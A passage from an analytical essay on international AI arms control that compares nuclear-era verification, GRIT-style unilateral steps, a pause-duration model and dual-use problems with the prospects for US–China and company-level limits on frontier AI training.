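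Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. The company also said its September pause in training and evaluating its strongest models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call on the same day for slower AI development"). But the essay proposed rules for everyone and did not promise that OpenAI would match what Anthropic had just done.

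| Osgood's rule | July letter | September pledge | November steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a concrete step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Announce it beforehand | No step to announce | Yes | Yes for the 14-day wait, no for the delay |
| Follow a schedule | No | Stages without dates | A January date that may slip |
| Let the rival check | No step to check | Partly, through evaluators | Very little |
| Invite the rival to respond | No, addressed to Washington | Indirectly, through governments | Indirectly, through legislation |
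| Do more as the rival responds | No | No | No |
| Keep the power to retaliate | Nothing given up | Yes | Yes |

The link between one side's conduct and the other's is the weakest point. Amodei did not offer to extend the delay if OpenAI or Google also waited, and competition law gave him a reason to address governments rather than those companies.

Competitors also had few ways to check the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and was going to spend the time on later stages anyway. American officials had a similar suspicion about the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could provide a more reliable check if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

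Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly to Anthropic's attempt to lead by example, because a leading company encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers inadequate. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give competitors a false idea of what attracts staff. A rival that sees Anthropic release a stronger model and announce a delay in the same season can reasonably ask which to copy. Osgood's rule about declaring a policy of reducing tension is meant to prevent this kind of mixed message.

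The message to China was more clearly mixed. In the November essay, Amodei praised the new incident hotline and wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, but he also repeated Anthropic's case for export controls and for staying ahead of authoritarian states. A Chinese official would have little reason to read the delay as conciliatory, because Amodei did not present it that way and a company cannot make foreign policy for Washington. A GRIT sequence between the two countries would have to come from a government.

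### A sequence for Washington and Beijing

The United States could go first more easily because it is ahead. The president could announce a six-month policy of reducing the danger of an AI conflict, say that it does not depend on a Chinese response, and invite China to respond in any way it likes. Officials would prepare all the steps in advance but announce them one at a time, each with a date.

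| American step | How China could check | A possible Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff the AI incident channel around the clock and report even minor incidents | Receive the notices and call at odd hours | Staff the other end and send notices |
| Publish repairs for flaws that American AI finds in software both countries use | Test the repairs | Publish repairs for other software |
| Invite Chinese experts to test an openly available American model | Take part in the tests | Host American experts for a similar test |
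| Keep AI-piloted vessels 50 nautical miles from China's coast for 90 days | Use radar and patrol aircraft | Keep similar vessels away from Taiwan |
| Leave chip export rules no tighter for six months | Read the published rules | Put off new limits on rare-earth exports |

None of these steps requires an American developer to stop training, so the United States could continue for six months without losing its lead. They also differ enough that China could refuse one and respond to another. The software repairs fit a suggestion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments may find it easier to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders than to restrict what it can do. A freeze on export rules would be the most controversial step, but it would leave existing controls in place, and officials could still prosecute smugglers.

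If China ignored the incident channel, the United States could keep sending notices with little effort or risk. If China instead sent armed drones into the waters that American vessels had left, the United States would return its vessels and continue the software repairs. Officials should decide beforehand how to answer a Chinese counter-offer, since the lack of such a plan helped stall the process in 1963.

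If China responded, the two governments could try steps that affect AI development itself. The United States could require its leading developers to wait 30 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and lengthen the wait if China imposed a similar rule. The US government would first need the legal power to impose this rule.

Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival that behaved well on small matters will do so when the stakes are higher and cheating is more tempting. Suppose that China loses 1 point by matching each of the five American steps and would gain 20 by cheating on a later limit on AI development. A government that planned to cheat would match all five, still end up 15 points ahead, and have a perfect record until the breach. The small steps are worth taking because they reduce accidents and may improve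 relations. But they don't justify accepting a limit that would let a cheater gain a decisive lead unless each government can check directly whether the other is complying.

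## Verification: what can be checked and for how long

Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps to a limit. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both sides knew that instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government had chosen its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept. No scientist had produced either number, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

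### Early enough to respond

No inspection system can catch every violation, and Cold War officials did not expect one to. *SALT II*, a paper defending the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles, calls verification adequate if timely discovery is likely enough to deter a significant violation. A violation is significant if it could change the military balance, and discovery is timely if the other side can still respond. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds that the standard should depend on the monitored country's record of compliance and on whether the victim could reverse the damage in time.

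This standard leaves room for argument. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker signal, so in theory a country could hide a test that way. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that the Soviet Union could find suitable rock, dig the cavity and conceal the digging, while supporters stressed how hard this would be. According to the preface to Allan Krass's book on verification, such disputes often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

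### How the START treaty worked

In the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, Washington and Moscow each accepted a limit of 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, each side declared the number, type and location of its missiles and bombers base by base so that the other could check compliance. A single visit can expose a false figure for one base, whereas a false national total is hard to expose without knowing about most of the bases.

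Each side used satellites to check the other's declared bases and search for undeclared ones. The treaty banned jamming the satellites or hiding missiles from them, and each side sometimes had to display missiles so that the other's satellites could photograph them. But satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the negotiators assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. Every Soviet SS-18, for example, counted as ten. Each side also shared data from its test flights, which helped the other check that a missile type did not carry more warheads than its assigned number.

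Inspectors visited declared bases at short notice to count and measure. About 30 foreign monitors lived near each of a few missile factories and checked every departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned or limited missile. A government that wanted extra missiles would have had to build them elsewhere, hide them from satellites and do without normal flight tests.

A small sample can catch a large violation. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, and inspectors open ten missiles chosen at random. The chance that all ten are clean is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the inspectors have about an 89 percent chance of finding the violation. If the country adds warheads to only one missile in fifty, the inspectors' chance falls to about 18 percent, but cheating on that scale would hardly affect the balance.

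Baker counts only one government allegation of a serious secret violation under START I, its successor New START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The public record cannot include cheating that nobody discovered, and the United States did miss some missiles. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Washington did not know that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a type the superpowers had agreed to eliminate, until East Germany announced in 1990 that it was scrapping its own.

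Nuclear inspectors did worst at finding undeclared sites. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret facilities, some next to buildings the inspectors visited, and the agency learned of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Many governments have since given the agency wider powers to investigate suspicious places, but it still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

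### Access that reassures and exposes

If inspection can work this well, rivals should be able to limit their weapons more often than they do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries refuse unrestricted inspection because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help a rival in a war. Fear of secret cheating does not explain the refusal, according to the paper, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

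In one model of arms control, one country chooses whether to arm, and the other decides whether to trust a deal, attack or build up its own forces. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the deal.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 6 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. The inspecting side gets 5 from honouring the deal. Attacking would give it 2 plus 4 times the chance of detection, because more thorough inspections also reveal more weaknesses. It would rather attack once that chance passes 75 percent, so both sides can accept inspections with a 60 to 75 percent chance of detecting cheating. If inspections reveal more secrets, and attacking is worth 2 plus 6 times the chance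 of detection, the upper limit falls to 50 percent. That is below the 60 percent needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

In the full model, if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections that detect cheating while exposing fewer other secrets could therefore make agreements possible even if the rivals trusted each other no more than before.

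The missiles covered by the INF negotiations were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed to monitor one missile factory with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

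That second change came under Gorbachev, so the case also supports the view that arms control follows political change. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that a change of leader or social unrest can itself make arms control possible.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the agency responsible for his personal security, where their findings could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but he had none. If Beijing kept inspectors out of a data centre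 that its army used, Washington could make the same mistake.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they come from only three periods of rivalry. Coe and Vaynman also judge the danger of inspection largely by what officials said about it, and officials who disliked a deal for other reasons could have cited spying as their objection.

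### What inspectors could check in AI

Training a leading AI model leaves more physical evidence than developing most software does. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories, and a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers and later check a random sample, although chips sold before an agreement would be harder to trace. Satellites can spot large data centres under construction, but inspectors would need new images often, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

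After finding a data centre, inspectors would still have to account for its computation to learn what it is doing, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Suppose that 30,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the operator declares a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations and says that customers used the rest, inspectors need evidence of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of customer work. The operator cannot claim that the chips were idle if power meters show them running at full load.

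Training records can help inspectors check the declared run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, along with the data and code. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matches the later copy. A match would show that the declared run took place, but the inspector would still need the power readings to judge whether another run took place at the same time.

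*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms control depends on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that no comparable method can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour before it occurs. Researchers can partly interpret a model's inner workings, but not well enough to settle a dispute. The objection is strong against a treaty about what models may do, but much weaker against a limit on training computation, which inspectors can measure. Such a limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

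### From nuclear lessons to six layers

Baker, who did most of the 2023 research as a contractor for OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about inspecting AI chips. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of legal powers, all of which arms control had overcome before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of chip inspections would be no more than that of nuclear inspections, on which the IAEA planned to spend about $150 million in 2022.

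This optimism depends on preparation. Engineers would first need a secure way to check chips without exposing the models and data on them. Baker also wanted governments to start with a limited inspection system and expand it, because the strongest nuclear systems had all grown out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But governments strengthened the IAEA's powers only after the near-disaster in Iraq, and they may not get such a warning about AI in time to use it.

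Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues worked out a more detailed scheme for checking projects that use thousands of chips for several months (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). They think each of the scheme's six layers could eventually verify compliance largely on its own.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Tampering by an untrustworthy supplier, and work on older chips without the features |
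| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic disguised to look legitimate |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated samples of training | Computation that the declared work does not explain | Fake code or data designed to pass the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an unhappy employee knows about, including secret sites | A small and loyal team |
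| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Well-rehearsed lies |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Well-hidden projects |

The technical layers are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems, and some of the necessary devices do not exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody does is 87 percent. That chance falls to 6 percent if the government picks 30 loyal people who each have a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it.

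Several layers of verification can also fail together. A network tap or power meter in a declared data centre cannot detect a secret data centre, so adding more of these devices would not help against the kind of cheating that defeated the IAEA in Iraq. Inspectors would have to trace the missing chips through factory and sales records, or hear about the site from an employee or a spy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run under full inspection to a plane trying to leave a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair only for data centres that inspectors know about.

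Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side would want to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected and how busy they were. These facts could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for war, and which data centres its spies and soldiers relied on. Even a series of reports confirming only that a company had complied might reveal when it ran its experiments.

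AI makes this worse, because a government can store the information it collects and analyse it later with better models. Daley fears a spiral in which each side withholds data for fear of exposure, critics grow doubtful and demand more intrusive checks, and those checks increase the fear. He wants joint tests of how much each monitoring method reveals, and a way for the inspected country to see what inspectors collected and kept. The factory sensor used for the INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent, but it only had to distinguish between two missiles. Monitoring a data centre would be harder, because the same chips may run commercial, scientific and military work.

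### Gan's clock

Even good inspectors need time to find a violation, and governments need time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how much time they would have during a pause in AI development. The scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their models more capable, while their stocks of chips keep growing. The paper estimates how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly resumed development.

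It would take longer than six months, because the follower learns partly from the leader. In a simplified version of the model, let *G* be the gap between them, *a* the follower's own rate of progress and *δ* the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower then moves at *a* + *δG*. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to learn, and the follower needs this many months to catch a leader that has stopped:

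*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

If the follower gets about a fifth of its progress from its own research and the rest from the leader, *δG*/*a* is about 3.9. A six-month lag makes *δ* about 0.13, so *T* is about 12 months. But the lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from them to estimate how much the follower learns from the leader.

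In the full model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with more chips and catches up faster, although the visible gap has not changed.

| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
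| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

This example is a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If *q* is the chance that the rival discovers the cheating in time and resumes its own programme, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This equals the 2.5 from pausing when *q* is about 32 percent, so a one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating.

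Gan assumes that discoveries occur at random at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ. For a 32 percent chance of discovery, inspectors need a rate of 0.032 if they have 12 months and twice that if they have six. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. The agreement can therefore last only until month 18.9, when the time a cheater needs to catch up falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

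Restart time also limits the agreement, which can last only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery. If both countries also have to do equally good safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could not reach an agreement at the basic monitoring cost. This counts against the expectation that rivals find restraint easier when the race is close.

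### How much the model can support

The direction of Gan's result is more believable than the dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause and nothing else changes, a secret restart becomes faster. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan says no evidence supports. They also assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the leader would take a fixed 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If that time shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the limit can fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

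Gan also treats the leader as losing its strategic position when the follower catches up. But in one of the model's scenarios, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, yet the leader restarts in month 36 and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. How long the follower takes to catch up therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

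The standard of deterrence is also uncomfortably low, because a country that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of discovery would succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted to stop nine attempts in ten would need a monitoring rate of about 0.19 per month at the start of the pause, which would cost it 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Senators asked to approve such a treaty might well reject the lower standard.

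The largest omission is the harm from exposed secrets, which Coe and Vaynman stress. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspections is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and Baker's estimate for AI suggests the same. If they are right, Gan's figure is too high for inspectors and equipment alone, and the harm from exposed secrets could be the larger burden. In the model, raising the monitoring cost from 27 to just over 47 would prevent an agreement from the start. Nobody has measured how much exposure would harm either country, so the model cannot show whether a real agreement would last more or less than 18.9 months.

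The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows. Gan takes that growth as given, but governments could slow it by limiting new chips as well as training. A freeze on new chips would be expensive, since ordinary customers use the same chips, but a partial limit could still keep the catch-up time from shrinking as quickly.

Governments could also agree to shorter pauses. In Gan's model, if a follower cheated undetected from the first day of an eleven-month pause, the leader would lose most of its advantage but still be slightly ahead when it restarted. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments then wanted to renew the pause, the follower would need only about nine months to catch up, so the second pause would have to be shorter than the first to give the same protection.

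## What fails to transfer to dual-use software

A pause in training is easier to define than most limits on AI, because a training run happens in a particular building and ends on a particular day. But much of what governments fear, such as an attack on a power grid, depends on how somebody uses a finished model. Missiles look like weapons, take a factory to reproduce, and belong to governments. By the early 1970s, the two superpowers also had rough parity in them. AI models differ on all these points, and each difference weakens some of the strategists' tools more than others.

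### When military and civilian versions look alike

Dual use alone does not prevent arms control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use. They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

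| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft after 1970: talks but no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They studied 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed over time. Five of those cases fell in the dead zone, and only one of the five, biotechnology, produced an agreement. That was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

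Rockets became easier to control as missiles and space launchers grew more distinct. When Washington and Moscow discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the larger space rockets still took off from well-known pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

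Arms control in space became harder as weapons became harder to tell from peaceful spacecraft. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because an armed satellite was then easy to recognise. A decade later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration feared that inspections would expose sensitive military and civilian information. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Yet CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, counts these weapons as a case of tacit restraint, although both superpowers had tested them. Dual-use ambiguity and the risk of exposing secrets may therefore be worse for verified treaties than for Schelling's unwritten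 limits.

Nuclear technology is the closest parallel to AI among the technologies governments have controlled, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments accepted inspections largely because inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear power, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

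| | Nuclear technology | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same plant can serve both purposes | The same file can serve both purposes |
| Development | Identical until work on the weapon itself begins | Identical, apart from some extra training |
| Location | A few isolated sites | Data centres that also serve ordinary customers |
| Time to convert | Shorter as the stock of material grows | Sometimes only the time it takes to type a request |
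| Range of uses | Electricity and a few military missions | Most office work, and much of what a military staff does |

Military and civilian uses are slightly harder to tell apart for AI than for nuclear technology, and AI is much more integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A Chinese inspector who examined the company's models to check their civilian uses might therefore learn something about American cyber weapons.

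Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" goes further than their evidence. They left out technologies that support weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as microprocessors, and AI mostly belongs in this group. By their own account, governments had little reason to limit these technologies, so the lack of agreements does not show that limits would have failed. The history of rockets also suggests that governments can make a technology's military and civilian uses easier to tell apart by changing where they put it. They could require companies to train their largest models in separate buildings that serve no customers and no army. Inspectors would then stumble on fewer secrets, though companies could no longer move chips freely between training models and serving customers.

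Dual use makes a verified ban on what finished models can do unworkable, because inspectors would have to examine the models that banks, hospitals and armies already run. It is a serious but surmountable problem for limits on training and a minor one for hotlines. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capability, but acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked this way, and navies could tolerate occasional minor collision damage, but nobody would accept the same delay for an engineered virus.

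### A limit on making is not a limit on having

Unlike missiles, trained models are files, so a country that stops building them can still get more by copying. Others can obtain a model's abilities if the developer publishes it, a spy steals it, or a competitor trains a new model on its answers (distillation). *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives some early examples. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but somebody leaked it on an internet forum. Other developers published an equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 within 14 months and of its image generator DALL·E within 15.

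Distillation is the hardest of these to prevent, because a company cannot sell a model's answers and also keep them secret. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

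Using a model also takes far less computation than training it. Suppose that a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that a page-long answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. A thief could then generate a million answers with 1/500,000 of the computation used for training. Chips still limit how many copies the thief can run at once, so a criminal group could get an expert assistant this way but could not run millions of them.

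Disarmament in the ordinary sense fails for AI models because they can be copied. A government can destroy a warhead, as Bush and Gorbachev promised to do in 1991, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. MAIM also becomes useless once training has finished and copies exist elsewhere, since bombing the data centre would not destroy those copies. Copying is less of a problem for GRIT, but a government that uses GRIT has to be able to reverse a step that its rival exploits, and nobody can take back a published model.

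A limit on new training can still work even if trained models are copied, but it needs other measures to support it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that export controls on chips may need matching controls on trained models above a certain size, and both governments would have to protect their developers against theft. Protecting the best models keeps them from terrorists, but it also makes their owner's lead look more lasting. That is a drawback because a country that can imitate its rival within months has less reason to fear permanent inferiority and less reason to attack.

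### Companies as parties

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit. Contractors built them, but no contractor could decide to make a larger one for itself or give away the design. AI companies make such decisions about their models all the time, so a government that promises restraint has to be able to impose it on them.

Washington can restrict access to a private company's AI models. In June 2026, as Goldstein describes, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also set a precedent for international inspection of private industry. During the negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed on an intrusive system. However, chemical weapons had only a small role in most armies,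 so those inspections put fewer military secrets at risk than AI inspections would.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to govern than models that run only on their developer's computers. A government can order a developer to add a safeguard to a model it hosts or to switch it off, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that Microsoft, Nvidia, Tencent and Huawei all added DeepSeek's R1 to their products within weeks of its release in January 2025. A limit on open-weight models therefore has to apply before publication. Such a limit would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because many Chinese developers compete by giving their models away.

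Companies that try to restrain themselves without their government face competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

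Schelling's tacit bargaining and Osgood's GRIT both increase this legal risk. American courts do not usually treat parallel conduct alone as an illegal agreement, but plaintiffs look for evidence such as a public invitation followed by matching restraint. Amodei might have supplied such evidence if he had offered to extend Anthropic's November delay in return for a matching delay by OpenAI.

Private ownership is therefore a serious obstacle to restraint among companies but a minor one to an agreement between governments. If Congress required every American developer to wait before using a new model in research, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, though getting Congress to pass such a law would be difficult.

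### Permanent second place

Arms control treaties from the 1970s onward mostly set similar ceilings for two similar forces. In AI, the leader may hope to stay ahead, and the follower will not agree to stay behind. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford index that put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, and observes that a country in that position does not typically agree to slow down. Other measures showed the gap widening by autumn, which gives the leader less reason to stop.

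China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, argues from nuclear history that credible talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable AI. That history supports the argument for limits on the number of weapons but not for smaller measures, since Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and the test ban in 1963, when the United States still had a large nuclear advantage.

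The essay proposes a rule that does not depend on parity. A country whose new model is far ahead of the state of the art would delay its release to give others time to repair their software, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. The rule restrains only the leader and benefits the follower at once, but it also gives the leader some protection if it later falls behind. China Books Review also suggests letting selected Chinese companies have Anthropic's engineers test their software with Mythos.

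*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, predicts that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently second. It concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their 2025 argument relied on a close race to make both sides want a truce, and the new proposal adds American pressure.

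Restricting China's supply of computing power could lead it to accept a freeze that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values an equal ceiling at 3, a frozen second place at 1 and defeat at 0, and that it has a 50 percent chance of drawing level if the race continues. Racing is then worth 1.5, so China would accept an equal ceiling but refuse to freeze the gap. If U.S. restrictions cut China's chance to 30 percent, racing is worth 0.9, and China would accept even second place.

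But throttling changes American incentives too. Suppose Washington values a lasting lead at 4, equality at 3 and a disaster at 0. Ignoring the risk of disaster, racing is worth 3.5 before throttling and 3.7 afterwards, so Washington would prefer racing to equality in both cases. It would offer equality only if it thought the chance of racing ending in disaster was above about 14 percent before throttling, or about 19 percent afterwards. The pressure that makes China more willing to sign therefore makes Washington less willing to offer terms that China would find fair.

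The threat may also confirm Chinese officials' existing suspicions. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling someone in Beijing how slowly the two Cold War rivals had learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and being told that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

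A short American pause might not need China's agreement. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, points out that the case for coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they would also slow down when there were fewer new American models to learn from. This effect would last only as long as the American lead.

A freeze that locks in the present gap cannot work without parity. An equal ceiling could, but the leader would have to give up its advantage by waiting at the ceiling while its rival caught up. The lack of parity matters little for incident hotlines and advance notice, and it can even help GRIT, because the stronger side can take the first step at less risk.

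### Is AI arms control a category error?

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject the whole project. In their view, arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete for the inputs to it, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in any inventory that an inspector could examine. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that makes this argument.)

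Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. Since China is behind in both models and chips, it would gain by slowing everyone else down. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China the inputs to AI and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves. They cite estimates that the West's hold on those inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

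Proposals to count models or certify that a model has no military use do make the category error. It is much less clear that limits on training do. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but they also want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold. To enforce such controls, American officials would need to know who has the chips and what the chips are used for, which is most of what an inspector would need to know.

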